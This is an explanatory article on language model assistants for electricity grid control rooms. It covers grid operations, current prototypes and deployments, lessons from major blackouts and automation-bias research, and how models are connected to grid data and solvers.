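# Language model assistants in power system control rooms

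## Control room work and the place of a language model

A language model assistant for a power system control room takes in alarms, outage requests, operating procedures or measurements and produces answers, drafts or advice in ordinary language for the people who run the grid. Research on such assistants is recent. NREL, a US national laboratory since renamed the National Laboratory of the Rockies, described its 2024 report on a prototype named eGridGPT as the first research effort to apply large language models to control room decisions. Two years later, one assistant was in daily use at the grid operator for most of California, where it helps staff review planned outages. Most of the others are prototypes, and they differ widely in how much of the work they would take over.

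### Who runs a grid

A grid stores almost no energy of its own, so generation has to match demand from second to second. Every line and transformer also has a limit on the power it can carry. Several kinds of organisation work to meet these constraints. A transmission operator runs the high-voltage lines and substations of one area. A balancing authority matches generation to demand, which holds the frequency of the alternating current near 60 hertz in North America and 50 in Europe, China and Australia. A reliability coordinator watches a much wider region and can give orders to the transmission operators and balancing authorities inside it when trouble in one area threatens the next. Distribution control rooms run the lower-voltage networks that supply homes and businesses. They usually have fewer measurements, and crews on site do more of the switching by hand.

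One organisation often holds several of these roles. The California Independent System Operator (California ISO) is the balancing authority for 80 per cent of the state and the reliability coordinator for much of the western United States. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) manages about 90 per cent of the Texas load and some 1,250 generating units, according to its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025).

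The system operator is the certified person on shift who monitors the grid and orders changes to it. In China the usual word is dispatcher.

### One shift at the desk

Vikas Singhvi of the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which utilities fund, divides the system operator's work into sense-making, decision-making and action-taking. Khuhro (2026) reports this scheme in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, an account of a 2026 engineering panel. Khuhro is a senior vice-president of OATI, which built the California assistant. That affiliation is relevant to some later claims, though not to this one.

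Sense-making begins at the handover, when the departing system operator explains which lines are out for maintenance, what weather is coming and which power station is having trouble. From then on, most information arrives through SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), the system that collects measurements and alarms from substations every few seconds and sends commands back. An alarm appears when a breaker opens, a voltage leaves its range or a communication link fails. Most alarms are routine, but in a storm they can come faster than anyone can read them. Kroposki, in *Generative AI for Grid Operations*, gives 1,000 alarms an hour as an example of the volume an assistant should help with. The system operator has to turn all this information into what psychologists call situation awareness, an understanding of the grid's present state, what it means and where it is heading.

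SCADA is part of a larger package, the energy management system (EMS), which also runs the state estimator. Meters drift, fail and report at slightly different times, so their raw readings are never quite consistent. The state estimator estimates the state of the whole grid that best fits all the readings. The usual method finds the state x that minimizes the sum of ((zᵢ − hᵢ(x)) / σᵢ)², where zᵢ is the reading from meter i, hᵢ(x) is what that meter should read if the grid were in state x, and σᵢ is the meter's typical error.

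For example, three identical lines might run between the same two substations. Their meters read 80, 80 and 110 megawatts (MW), and a fourth meter, which measures their total power, reads 240 MW. Such lines must carry equal power, so at least one reading is wrong. If all four meters are equally accurate, the best fit is 82.5 MW per line. The third reading differs from its fitted value by 27.5 MW, far more than any of the others. The program discards that reading, solves again and gets 80 MW per line.

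The EMS then runs contingency analysis, a repeated calculation of whether the grid would stay within limits if any one element failed. Engineers call this the N-1 test because it considers the grid with all N elements but one. Suppose the three lines are each rated at 100 MW and carry 80 MW, for a total of 240 MW. All three are within their limits, but if one trips, the other two must carry 120 MW each, 20% more than their rating. They heat up and sag, and if nobody reduces their load in time, one of them may also trip, leaving the last line to carry all 240 MW. Many lines have a higher short-term rating, but they can run at it only for minutes.

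So a grid with no overloads can still fail the test. To pass, the three lines together may carry no more than 200 MW, which is the most that two of them could carry if the third failed. The system operator therefore has to reduce the transfer by 40 MW before any failure occurs. For n identical lines of rating R, the secure total is (n − 1)R. Real lines are rarely identical, and power divides among them according to their electrical impedance, so the EMS solves the network equations separately for each possible failure, of which there may be thousands.

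The operators must now decide how to respond. They could raise output at power stations on the receiving side and lower it at those on the sending side, which is known as redispatch. Opening or closing a breaker elsewhere might shift power onto another path. If one of the three lines is due out for maintenance that afternoon, they can postpone the outage. Disconnecting customers is the last resort. Kroposki describes this step with the psychologist Gary Klein's model of recognition-primed decisions, in which an experienced person recalls a similar past case, mentally or on a simulator tests the action that worked then, and takes it if the test succeeds. This works less well when there is no similar past case. By Kroposki's figures, the winter peak in Texas on 15 February 2021 was 69 gigawatts, above the 67 gigawatts given for an extreme winter. Kroposki says operators most need assistance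 in abnormal and emergency operation, where there are also the fewest examples to learn from.

To act, the system operator telephones a power station or sends it an electronic dispatch instruction, opens a breaker through SCADA, or issues a switching order. A switching order is a numbered list of steps that a crew follows to open, close, ground and tag equipment. The operator then records the action in the log. Mistakes at this stage can directly damage equipment or hurt people. For example, re-energising a line too early can kill the crew working on it.

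### What a language model is

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. It takes a stretch of text and computes the probability of each possible next word or piece of a word. A program builds an answer by picking one, adding it to the text and running the calculation again. Training sets the adjustable numbers, first using a huge amount of text and then using examples of instructions and good responses.

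A language model's training ends long before a shift begins, so nothing in the model reflects the breaker that opened at 14:02. The same calculation produces both true and false sentences, so a hallucination (a fluent statement that the model's sources do not support) looks like any other sentence. ERCOT's 2025 paper lists four more problems: a shortage of grid-specific training data, missing safety guardrails, weak adaptation to physical principles and a limited context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). According to Choi (2026) in *Control Room of the Future*, the data shortage arises partly because confidentiality agreements keep grid data out of training sets and extreme events may never have been in them. Harvard SEAS's *Bringing GPT to the grid* describes an early study of language models for the energy sector, co-authored by Harvard engineer Na Li and Le Xie.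 Li wanted models that could answer "I don't know", and Xie called the technology a co-pilot and "not a pilot yet".

Developers add three things to get round some of this.

Retrieval means finding passages or records and giving them to the model so that it answers from them. Khuhro's example is the question "Which outages impact COI?" Grid staff in the West use COI to mean the California-Oregon Intertie, a group of transmission lines, but a general-purpose chatbot may take it for a certificate of insurance. A program that first fetches the operator's glossary and current outage list gives the model what it needs to answer.

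A tool call is a structured request by the model that another program run a calculation or fetch data. In the three-line example, the model would request a power flow calculation with one line out. An ordinary power flow program would calculate 120 MW on each remaining line, against a rating of 100 MW, and the model would put the result into a sentence. The number comes from the solver, but the model still determines which case is run and how the result is worded.

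An agent is a language model that works towards a goal over several steps and tool calls. EPRI (2026) presented Raphson, a grid study assistant, in March. Raphson drafts a scope of work for an engineer to approve, sets up batches of simulations, fixes simple problems in the grid model and writes the report.

### The software that grid operators already call AI

Most grid operators mean something else when they say they use AI. Kroposki traces grid operators' use of AI back to the expert systems of the 1980s, which applied if-then rules taken from human specialists. Machine learning came next and is now used mainly for forecasting. ERCOT's list of current uses is typical. One tool forecasts how much charge the state's batteries hold, another forecasts the demand of large flexible loads, and a third, still in development when the paper came out, looks for errors behind odd market prices. The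 forecasting tools average the results of several statistical models and forecast two hours, a day and a week ahead. Language models appear in the same paper only among potential uses, such as searching internal documents and recommending actions during emergencies.

Six grid operators, from Australia, California, Texas, Ireland, Denmark and Great Britain, compared their work on AI in September 2024 and reported similar activities. According to ISON's *Artificial Intelligence in Power Systems* (2024), most were exploring machine learning for forecasting and for setting reserves. The Australian operator, AEMO, had a model that estimates forecast uncertainty from weather, season and history, and raises the reserve above the level set by the traditional fixed rule when uncertainty is large. Several operators had given staff general AI assistants for office work, and some had built chatbots on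 narrow subjects, including desk procedures. Decision support for operations was still at the scoping research stage.

The widest survey is *The impact of the growing use of machine learning/Artificial Intelligence* (2024) by CIGRE, the international association of power engineers. It draws on 109 participants, including 58 grid operators, from 26 countries. It picked out five use cases by maturity and interest: renewable forecasting, assessment of whether the grid would stay stable after a disturbance, alarm management and reporting, visual inspection of equipment, and congestion management. The answers date from late 2022 and early 2023, within months of ChatGPT's release, so they are a baseline for machine learning in general but poor evidence about language models.

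The older software is also easier to check. A forecast is a number that can be compared with the actual value the next day. An optimisation program, such as the one that chooses the cheapest set of power stations to run, works under explicit limits, and a second program can test whether the answer respects them. A language model takes in and returns free text. Two good summaries of the same alarm flood may have almost no sentences in common, and a bad summary may differ from a good one only in what it leaves out.

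### Four levels of authority

How much checking an assistant needs depends on what it is allowed to do. The proposals fall into four levels of permission, and the example of the three overloaded lines can illustrate each level.

1. *Answers questions.* A system operator asks which procedure covers an overload on these lines, and the assistant returns the passage.
2. *Drafts documents.* The assistant writes the study report, the log entry or the switching order, and a person checks and signs it.
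3. *Recommends actions.* The assistant proposes cutting the transfer by 40 MW and names the power stations that should change their output.
4. *Executes actions.* The assistant sends the dispatch instruction or the breaker command itself.

Singhvi distinguishes process automation (reports, plans, technical studies) from decision support (detecting patterns, suggesting actions), which is roughly the difference between drafting and recommending. According to Khuhro's account of the panel, confusing the two is a common cause of failed expectations.

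A level applies to an action rather than a product. SEA-IT, an alarm tool shown in Kroposki's slides, proposes steps one at a time and waits for a yes or no. The system operator uses the same keystroke to approve re-running a power flow, which affects only a computer model, and redispatching generation, which changes the output of real power stations. If the tool carries out a step once the operator presses yes, the operator's judgement is the only check between recommendation and execution. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice or the absence of any without enough checking, can make that check less reliable. Even at the lowest level, a tool can influence decisions, because an answer that omits the one alarm that mattered can steer a decision just as a recommendation can.

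Liability is another reason assistants stay at the lower levels. An interviewee told the environmental news outlet Dialogue Earth that current legislation in China cannot assign responsibility for errors that AI tools make, so grid operators that put reliability first use AI in dispatch mostly to assist decisions.

### Roles and how far each has come

Outage review is the only role in which a language model has clearly reached daily use. Smart Energy International reported California ISO's pilot of OATI's Genie in July 2025 (*California ISO pilots OATI's generative AI platform purpose-built for the energy industry*, 2025). At the 2026 panel, Khuhro reported that the system was live in production and that human reviewers kept final authority. Latitude Media describes component agents that scan requests for operational keywords and compare them with past outages. Khuhro's account is good evidence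 that staff use the system, but weaker evidence of how well it works, because it comes from a vendor.

EPRI has put aLLarMa, a tool that answers questions about alarm records, on a public demonstration site. Since 2026, the tool has also suggested basic actions. SEA-IT, from the same laboratory as eGridGPT, runs on local computers and has funding from the US Department of Energy.

Raphson and GridMind handle contingency studies. GridMind is an agent system that Argonne National Laboratory presents as a "reasoning co-pilot" for system operators. In switching, *Power Robot Operation Ticket Intelligent Understanding and Execution System* (Lai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a language model the most authority by having it interpret operation tickets, the Chinese counterpart of switching orders, for robots that carry them out. *Power system operational reliability evaluation with retrieval-augmented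 generation enhanced large language model* (Cheng, Zhao and colleagues) addresses the more limited task of checking dispatch operations against the regulations.

Several research groups have studied fault response. Zhou, Liu and colleagues at the East China branch of State Grid, the country's largest utility, built an assistant that advises on transmission line faults and tested it on a standard 39-node model network (*采用知识增强大语言模型的输电线路故障处置智能辅助决策方法*). Chehade and Zhu (2026) trained a model to propose which further lines to open when a utility cuts power to part of its network for public safety (*Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid*).

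China Daily (2025) reports that a dispatcher in Jiaxing, China, handled a tripping fault with help from Qihang, a "virtual chief dispatcher" for the distribution network, hours after a typhoon made landfall on 30 July 2025. It is unclear whether Qihang uses a language model, so it is not a confirmed example of one in use.

Restoration means bringing supply back after an outage in an order that keeps the grid stable. The main example of a language model for this work is GAIA. In *A large language model for advanced power dispatch*, Cheng, Zhao and colleagues trained it for several dispatch tasks, including black start, the restart of a grid that has lost all power.

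These named systems are American and Chinese. The information from the ISON meeting covers Europe and Australia only up to September 2024, and pilots may well have started there since.

In the table, "research" means work on test networks, recorded data or demonstrations, "pilot" means a trial by a grid operator's own staff, and "daily use" means staff routinely work with the assistant.

| Role | Level of authority | Stage | Examples |
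|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms | Answers questions; recommends actions | Research, with a public demonstration | aLLarMa (EPRI); SEA-IT (Choi) |
| Outage review | Answers questions; drafts documents | Daily use at California ISO, after a pilot in 2025 | Genie (Khuhro) |
| Switching orders | Drafts documents; executes actions where robots carry out the order | Research | Operation ticket robots (Lai and colleagues) |
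| Contingency studies | Answers questions; drafts documents | Research | Raphson (EPRI); GridMind (Argonne National Laboratory) |
| Fault response | Recommends actions | Research; Qihang is in use but may not be a language model | Line fault advice (Zhou and colleagues); corrective switching (Chehade and Zhu); Qihang (China Daily) |
| Restoration | Recommends actions | Research | GAIA (Cheng and colleagues) |

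## What past blackouts show about operators and their tools

Language model assistants are too new to have a record in large blackouts, but the control room software they would work alongside has a long one. Alarm software, state estimators and contingency analysis failed or fell short during several of the worst grid failures since 2000. Official investigators reconstructed what operators saw and did, often to the second. By then psychologists had spent two decades studying how people work with automation that is usually right, and their research explains much of what the investigators found.

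### Ohio, 14 August 2003

The blackout of 14 August 2003 hit an area of the north-eastern United States and Ontario where about 50 million people lived. It interrupted 61,800 MW of demand, according to the official report, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*. Some parts of the United States had no power for four days. The trouble began in northern Ohio, where the utility FirstEnergy ran the transmission lines and the Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO) was its reliability coordinator.

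MISO was the first to lose an accurate view of the grid. At 12:15 its state estimator returned a result that did not match the measurements, because a line had gone out of service and the computer model still showed it in service. An analyst corrected the model and had good results by 13:07. But he had switched off the trigger that ran the program every five minutes, and he went to lunch without switching it back on. His colleagues discovered this at about 14:40. By then another line, Stuart–Atlanta in southern Ohio, had tripped, and the model was wrong again. At 15:09 a MISO operator mistakenly told an engineer that Stuart–Atlanta was in service. About 20 minutes later MISO telephoned PJM, the neighbouring reliability coordinator, and learned that it was not. The state estimator and contingency analysis were back in full automatic operation at 16:04, two minutes before the blackout could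 no longer be prevented.

FirstEnergy had meanwhile lost Eastlake 5, a 597 MW generating unit on Lake Erie, at 13:31. That left the Cleveland area more dependent on imported power, though still within limits. The last valid alarm reached the control room at 14:14. The alarm program then stalled while processing an event, and new data piled up until the buffers overflowed. SCADA kept collecting valid measurements and sending them to the neighbours. Only the alarms had stopped, and FirstEnergy's EMS had no function to alert anyone to that failure.

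At 14:41 the server that ran the alarm program failed. Its software, including the stalled alarm program, moved to a backup server, which failed at 14:54. Screens that normally refreshed every one to three seconds took up to 59 seconds. Some of the paper chart recorders kept scrolling and drew flat lines at the last reading they had received, and nobody seems to have noticed. Both failures triggered automatic pages to the IT staff, who restarted the first server at 15:08, saw all the expected processes running and considered the job done. They had not told the system operators about the failures and did not ask them whether alarms were coming in.

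Three 345-kilovolt lines then tripped in 36 minutes: Harding–Chamberlin at 15:05:41, Hanna–Juniper at 15:32:03 and Star–South Canton at 15:41:35. None was loaded above its emergency rating, and the first was loaded to only 44% of that rating. Each had touched a tree that FirstEnergy had allowed to grow too tall. No alarm sounded for any of the trips, but the control room operators received phone calls about them.

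| Time | Caller | Report | Response at FirstEnergy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:32 | American Electric Power (AEP), a neighbouring utility | Star–South Canton had tripped and reclosed at 14:27 | The operators had seen nothing at their end of the line |
| 15:19 | AEP | Equipment at the substation confirmed the trip | There had been no alarm, so the operator saw no problem |
| From 15:35 | Two power stations and FirstEnergy's own centre in Pennsylvania | Voltage spikes; fault recorders had started up | The operators suspected trouble, but on somebody else's network |
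| 15:36 | MISO | Another line would overload if Hanna–Juniper tripped | The operators did not know that Hanna–Juniper had tripped four minutes earlier |
| 15:45 | A tree-trimming crew | A tree had caused a fault on Eastlake–Juniper | The screen showed power flowing on that line; the real fault was on Hanna–Juniper, close by |
| 15:45 | AEP | More lines were overloaded | The operators accepted that Star–South Canton was out |
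| 15:56 | PJM | Sammis–Star was above its emergency limit | The operators could not confirm it and thought AEP had lost something large |

The answer at 15:19 is the most instructive. An operator with a working alarm system can reasonably infer from its silence that nothing has tripped. The inference fails only when the alarm program has stopped, which looks the same to the operator as a grid with no trips. FirstEnergy's staff had reason to suspect the alarms. One employee who had worked on the desk told investigators that alarm failures were not unusual and that this one did not surprise him.

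Other weaknesses kept operators from putting the clues together. The operators responsible for voltages and for lines sat across the hall from each other and kept separate handwritten logs. The room had no wall map showing which lines were out. At 15:42 an operator finally told the IT staff that nothing on the computers seemed to be updating. Around 15:45 the shift supervisor told his manager that they appeared to be losing the system, but FirstEnergy never declared an emergency.

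By then the smaller 138-kilovolt lines were overloading and sagging, and sixteen of them eventually tripped. The 345-kilovolt Sammis–Star line tripped at 16:05:57, after its protective relay measured high current and low voltage and reacted as if to a short circuit. The failure then became a cascade, in which each trip overloaded other equipment faster than anyone could respond. Within seven minutes more than 508 generating units had shut down.

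FirstEnergy's operators therefore had an hour between the first of the three trips and the cascade. Just before 15:05, their grid could have survived any one of more than 800 possible failures. After the first trip it no longer could, and the policies of NERC, the industry body for grid reliability in North America, required them to restore that ability within 30 minutes. Late in the hour, the only remedy was to disconnect customers. The Task Force calculated that cutting 1,500 MW around Cleveland and Akron, more than a fifth of the area's demand, would have kept Sammis–Star in service and averted the blackout. Elsewhere in its report, though, the Task Force wrote that 15:46 may already have been too late.

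Working alarms would have given FirstEnergy's staff most of an hour to find the right action, but they probably would not have been enough by themselves. The company's contingency analysis was likely running that afternoon, but nobody consulted it. FirstEnergy had few breakers it could use to disconnect customers remotely, and its operators had never practised a major emergency on a simulator. Even AEP and PJM, which could see the overload on Star–South Canton, spent the line's last minutes in service arranging to curtail 350 MW of power sales, which would have had little effect on that line.

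### Italy, the US Southwest, and Spain and Portugal

Six weeks later the Swiss coordination centre, ETRANS, had working tools, a correct estimate of the coming overload and a written instruction for dealing with it. The *Final Report of the Investigation Committee on the 28 September 2003 Blackout* (2004), from UCTE, the association of continental European grid operators, describes the sequence. At 03:01 electricity arced from the Mettlen–Lavorgo line to a tree, and the line tripped. Much of its power moved to another Swiss line, Sils–Soazza, which could carry the overload for about 15 minutes before the heat made it sag too far. The one operator on shift at ETRANS spent ten of those minutes coordinating attempts to reclose the first line. An automatic device blocked them because the alternating voltages at the two ends were more than 30 degrees out of phase.

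At 03:11 ETRANS telephoned the Italian grid operator, GRTN, and asked it to cut imports by 300 MW. GRTN had done so by 03:21, but the cut was too small. The Sils–Soazza line tripped at 03:25, Italy's remaining links to the north tripped within about 12 seconds, and the Italian grid collapsed two and a half minutes after that. Sicily, the last region to recover, had full supply again at 21:40.

Under ETRANS's checklist for the loss of Mettlen–Lavorgo, the operator should instead have asked GRTN to stop the pumps that were moving water up into Italy's storage reservoirs, which were using about 3,500 MW. GRTN could have done that in about five minutes, and the committee concluded that it would have made the grid secure again. At 03:11, five minutes of the 15-minute limit remained, so this request would have been just in time. The operators did not know about the limit. An assistant that displayed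 the checklist entry and the deadline at 03:01 could plausibly have prevented this blackout. A second person on the shift might also have prevented it, and ETRANS set about recruiting one.

The two sides later disagreed about the telephone call. ETRANS said it had reported the tripped line and the overload, while GRTN said it had heard only the request for a 300 MW cut. Neither gave the committee a recording. The Swiss Federal Office of Energy (SFOE) blamed Italy's slow reaction, but UCTE's calculations only partly support that explanation. A faster cut of 300 MW might have saved the line, but only if the weather was favourable and every tree was at its proper distance, and even then with no margin for error.

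In the US Southwest on 8 September 2011 the whole disturbance lasted 11 minutes. A 500-kilovolt line in Arizona tripped, as it had in July of that year without serious consequences. This time its power moved onto lower-voltage equipment to the north and overloaded transformers there. Their protective relays disconnected them at 127% of normal rating, not far above the emergency rating of 110%, which left operators no time to step in. About 2.7 million customers lost power, including all of San Diego. The losses that FERC and NERC (2012) list for five utilities add up to some 7,800 MW. (FERC is the US federal energy regulator.)

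None of the utilities had good information about its neighbours' grids. Several left a 92-kilovolt network that ran parallel to the higher-voltage lines out of their studies, because the usual definition of the bulk grid starts at 100 kilovolts. After the trip, that network carried 12% of the lost line's power. In the reliability coordinator's real-time model, a key transformer also had half the impedance it had in the coordinator's planning model, which changed the calculated loading by about 16%. One transmission operator lost its contingency analysis more than half an hour before the event and told nobody. The reliability coordinator's screens showed limit violations in that operator's area, but because the operator hadn't called, the coordinator had no reason to think it couldn't see them.

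After the line tripped, the coordinator's staff had more alarms than they could rank, and the telephones kept ringing. Each of its two offices had one person watching real-time conditions and another running studies. The person on the study desk left it to answer calls and help watch the alarms. The coordinator issued no orders during the 11 minutes. Faster information in those minutes would have had limited use because the cascade began within seconds of the first trip. According to FERC and NERC, better models of the neighbouring grids would have let operators start extra generation beforehand, which might have prevented the cascade.

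Spain and Portugal lost their entire mainland power supply on 28 April 2025. *28 April blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2025), by ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, describes it as Europe's most significant power system event in over two decades. According to the trade publication Digital Substation, the first generators tripped at 12:32 and the collapse took roughly 90 seconds. It reports losses of 25,638 MW in Spain, where restoration took 16 hours, and 5,900 MW in Portugal, where it took 12 hours.

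The final ENTSO-E report (2026) attributes the blackout to a combination of factors, including oscillations, rapid reductions in output, generator disconnections and gaps in voltage and reactive power control. Reactive power is the part of the flow that supports voltage without delivering energy. After 12:32 only automatic equipment could have acted in time, because nobody can read a recommendation, check it and telephone a power station in 90 seconds. Better information could have helped operators only before then, for instance by showing that the plants available that day could not hold the voltage down if conditions changed.

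All of these warnings look clearer in hindsight than they were at the time. The JRC, the European Commission's research centre, compared the large blackouts of 2003 and found that they tended to start with something trivial, such as a tree contact, while other equipment happened to be unavailable. Operators see trivial events every day, and nearly all of them cause no serious problem.

### Situation awareness and recognition

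Mica Endsley's *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (1995) divides situation awareness into three levels: perceiving the facts (level 1), understanding them (level 2) and projecting what comes next (level 3). FirstEnergy's operators failed at level 1 because they did not know which lines were in service for most of an hour. The ETRANS operator had the facts and understood that the Sils–Soazza line was overloaded, but did not project when it would fail.

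Failures of perception seem to be the most common errors of situation awareness. Jones and Endsley (1996), in *Sources of Situation Awareness Errors in Aviation*, classified errors from incident reports by pilots and air traffic controllers. About 76% were errors of perception, 20% of comprehension and under 4% of projection. People report only what they notice, so these figures may understate subtle errors of projection. They still suggest that a tool that brings the right fact to an operator's attention is more useful than its modest role implies.

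Klein based his model of recognition-primed decisions on interviews he and his colleagues held with fire commanders in the 1980s about difficult incidents. In about four out of five decisions, the commander had acted on a recognised pattern without comparing options. Recognising a situation also creates expectations, so an unexpected event should make the person doubt the recognition and look again.

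The Ohio operators mistook 14 August for an ordinary hot day with high demand and somewhat low voltages, which they had handled many times, and they were slow to doubt that judgement. The calls reporting disturbances did not fit it, but each call on its own had an innocent explanation, such as a faulty relay or a problem at a neighbouring utility. A language model that retrieves similar past events could reinforce or correct this kind of error. A list of previous hot afternoons would have confirmed what the operators already believed, when they needed to be told that three unrelated callers had reported disturbances in the same area.

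### What automation does to the people who watch it

Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) was about industrial process control, but its argument applies readily to power system control rooms. Designers who consider people unreliable automate what they can and leave people the rest. The operator's main task becomes watching a machine that rarely fails, which people do badly. When it does fail, operators have to take over in unusual conditions, using skills they have rarely practiced. If the computer makes decisions because it can weigh more factors faster than a person, the operator cannot check each decision as it is made, and can at best judge whether the result looks acceptable. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which seldom needs a human, may require the greatest investment in training.

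*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) describes an experiment in which students performed a simulated flying task. Half had a computer aid that monitored the gauges, and half had only the gauges. When the aid did not report an event, its users responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without the aid. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, its users followed it about 65% of the time, even though other instruments contradicted it and the experimenters had said those instruments were fully reliable.

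The experiment separates two forms of automation bias. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not report it, and a commission error is taking a wrong action because the machine recommended it. FirstEnergy's operators made omission errors, and they also used the lack of alarms to dismiss people who told them something was wrong. An alarm assistant that leaves out an important alarm invites omission errors, and one that recommends breaker operations can cause commission errors as well.

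The harm from an automation failure may depend on which part of the work was automated. *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) distinguishes four stages, each of which can be automated to a different degree: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch and colleagues, 2014) used this scheme in a meta-analysis of 18 experiments. More automation improved routine performance and, less strongly, reduced workload, but it also reduced people's situation awareness and worsened their performance when the automation failed. The harm was most likely once automation moved from analysing information to selecting actions. In a control room, that boundary falls roughly between an assistant that answers questions and one that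 recommends what to do.

A serious objection to applying these results to grid control rooms is that most of the experiments used students or simplified tasks. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested licensed nuclear operators in a full-scale simulator and stated their result in the title, *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*. Professionals who know a plant deeply and work in teams may not lose track of it as easily as a student who has just learned the task. System operators resemble the nuclear crews more than the students, but none of these experiments tested system operators, so the size of the effect in a grid control room is unknown.

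The evidence on skill loss comes from professionals in other fields. Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, had 16 airline pilots fly a simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' handling of the controls and scanning of instruments had held up fairly well, but they had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising instrument failures. This is worrying for control rooms, where nearly all the work is mental. In a study of 19 endoscopists in Poland, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) found that the share of colonoscopies done without AI in which doctors detected a precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after their clinics introduced AI detection. The study was observational, so other changes over those months could account for part of the drop.

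### Applying the record to language model assistants

Blackout reports are a biased sample because investigators write them only when tools and people have failed. Nobody publishes a long report when an alarm leads an operator to reduce a transfer in time. The reports therefore cannot show that control rooms would be safer with less software. The Task Force itself recommended better real-time tools, along with better training and mandatory reliability standards.

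The Ohio record contains a good argument for an assistant, provided it reads the right data and compares them. SCADA was still delivering correct breaker positions, and the callers' reports were mostly right. Software that transcribed the calls and compared them with the breaker data could have found by about 14:35 that AEP was right and the alarm log was wrong. But an assistant that relied on the alarm log would have wrongly reported that no line had tripped since 14:14, giving the operators another reason to dismiss the calls.

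The first thing to establish about an assistant is whether operators would notice if it failed. A stalled alarm program produces nothing, but a language model that has lost its live data can keep producing fluent summaries of old data, which makes it more like FirstEnergy's chart recorders. Showing the age of the newest measurement beside every answer would expose that fault. So would a separate program that sends a dummy alarm through the whole chain every few minutes and warns the operator if it does not arrive. FirstEnergy's IT staff checked that the processes were running, and a dummy alarm would have shown them that no alarms were getting through. No comparable check exists for an up-to-date summary that omits the one alarm that mattered. The comparison with 2003 does not extend to this case, because the assistant is running normally apart from that omission.

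Someone then has to catch the error, which takes time. Noticing the problem and carrying out the remedy use up part of the time limit, and the operator can check an answer only in what remains. In Italy the limit was 15 minutes and stopping the pumps took five, which left ten for noticing, deciding, checking and telephoning. If an assistant had quoted the ETRANS checklist, an operator could have compared its answer with the checklist in seconds. Checking a recommendation to redispatch six power stations would have required a power flow calculation and someone able to judge it. In Spain and Portugal there was no time for checking. In outage review, a reviewer may have days, and a mistake can still come to light before anyone opens a breaker. Past blackouts are therefore much less relevant to an outage-review assistant like California ISO's than to one that sorts alarms or advises on faults.

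It is harder to find out whether operators keep their skills when they use an assistant, because the loss is slow and shows only in an emergency. In *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms*, Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues (2021) drew on their decades of control room experience to say which tasks suit automation. They favour partial automation of repetitive work, since bored people make mistakes. They also note that some high-impact tasks are so rare that a person may never perform them in a whole career but must still be able to. They want every new tool to let staff take manual control when it malfunctions.

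Being able to take manual control is of little use to an operator who is out of practice. If an assistant drafts every assessment of a line fault, operators only approve text during the routine faults they used to learn from. A utility could counter this by running simulator sessions in which the assistant is switched off or gives wrong advice, and by having operators work some ordinary shifts without it. Cassiadoro and colleagues do not report how quickly a system operator's judgement fades or how much practice preserves it. A control room that adopts an assistant could start measuring this by testing its operators unaided before the assistant arrives and again a year later.

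## Connecting the model to grid data and calculations

An assistant could have helped or misled the Ohio operators in 2003, depending on which data it read. Before developers give a language model any control room task, they decide what data it can access, which programs it can start and whose permission it needs. They also decide how a number gets from a database to the screen, and whether the model runs on the utility's own computers or someone else's.

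### From a question to a sentence on the screen

Suppose a system operator begins the morning shift by typing "Which lines exceeded 90% of rating last night?" The language model has no record of last night. The program around it therefore adds today's date to the question, along with a list of tools. Each entry in the list gives a tool's name, its purpose and the arguments it needs. The model then writes a tool call, which might look like this:

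`line_loading(start="4 Dec 22:00", end="5 Dec 06:00", above=0.90)`

An ordinary program reads this text, checks that the tool exists and the times are valid, and sends a query to the historian, the database where a utility keeps past measurements. For each line, the query divides the measured flow by the rating and keeps any result above 0.90. A line that carried 372 megavolt-amperes (MVA, the usual unit for line ratings) against a rating of 400 is at 93%. The program returns the matching rows to the model, which writes something like "One line exceeded 90% of its rating, with a peak of 93% at 23:40."

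The operator didn't specify the hours or the rating, so the model or the tool had to choose them. If the flow is compared with an emergency rating of 440 MVA instead, it is only 85% of the rating, and the line drops off the list. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, so the operator can spot the difference only if the answer shows the hours and rating used.

Gaps in the data are harder to see. If a meter stopped reporting at 23:00, the query finds no later reading above 90%, and the line looks lightly loaded. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, 2026) describes an assistant for the Greek transmission grid that checks for such gaps. The assistant works on a digital twin, a computer model of a particular grid that uses the grid's measurements and lets people simulate actions. The software compares the number of samples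 it received with the number it expected. If fewer than half arrived, it gives a warning about missing data instead of an answer.

A database query isn't enough if the line has no meter, or if the operator wants to know what would have happened if a neighbouring line had tripped. The tool call then has to start a power flow program, which solves the network equations for each hour and compares the calculated flows with the ratings. If the program fails to find a solution, the Greek system reports the result as unavailable. A carelessly written tool might instead return an empty list, and the model would then answer "No lines exceeded 90%" even though the calculation had failed.

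The model can also make an error at the last step, when it copies numbers into its sentence. The Greek system doesn't let the model write numbers. It gives each result a label, such as F1, and links the label to a value, a unit, a time and the tool that produced the result. The model writes "Peak loading was F1", and the software fills in the figure. If the model's draft contains a number of its own or an unknown label, the software withholds the draft and shows a standard summary instead.

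### Documents, grid models, databases and solvers

Searching documents is the simplest way to ground an answer. A program splits manuals and procedures into passages, ranks them by how closely they match the question and gives the closest matches to the model. California ISO's Genie answers questions about operating procedures this way and, according to Khuhro, cites its sources. Document search suits procedural questions such as "What should I do when a line reaches 90%?" If an operator asked for last night's loadings, it could at best find an existing report.

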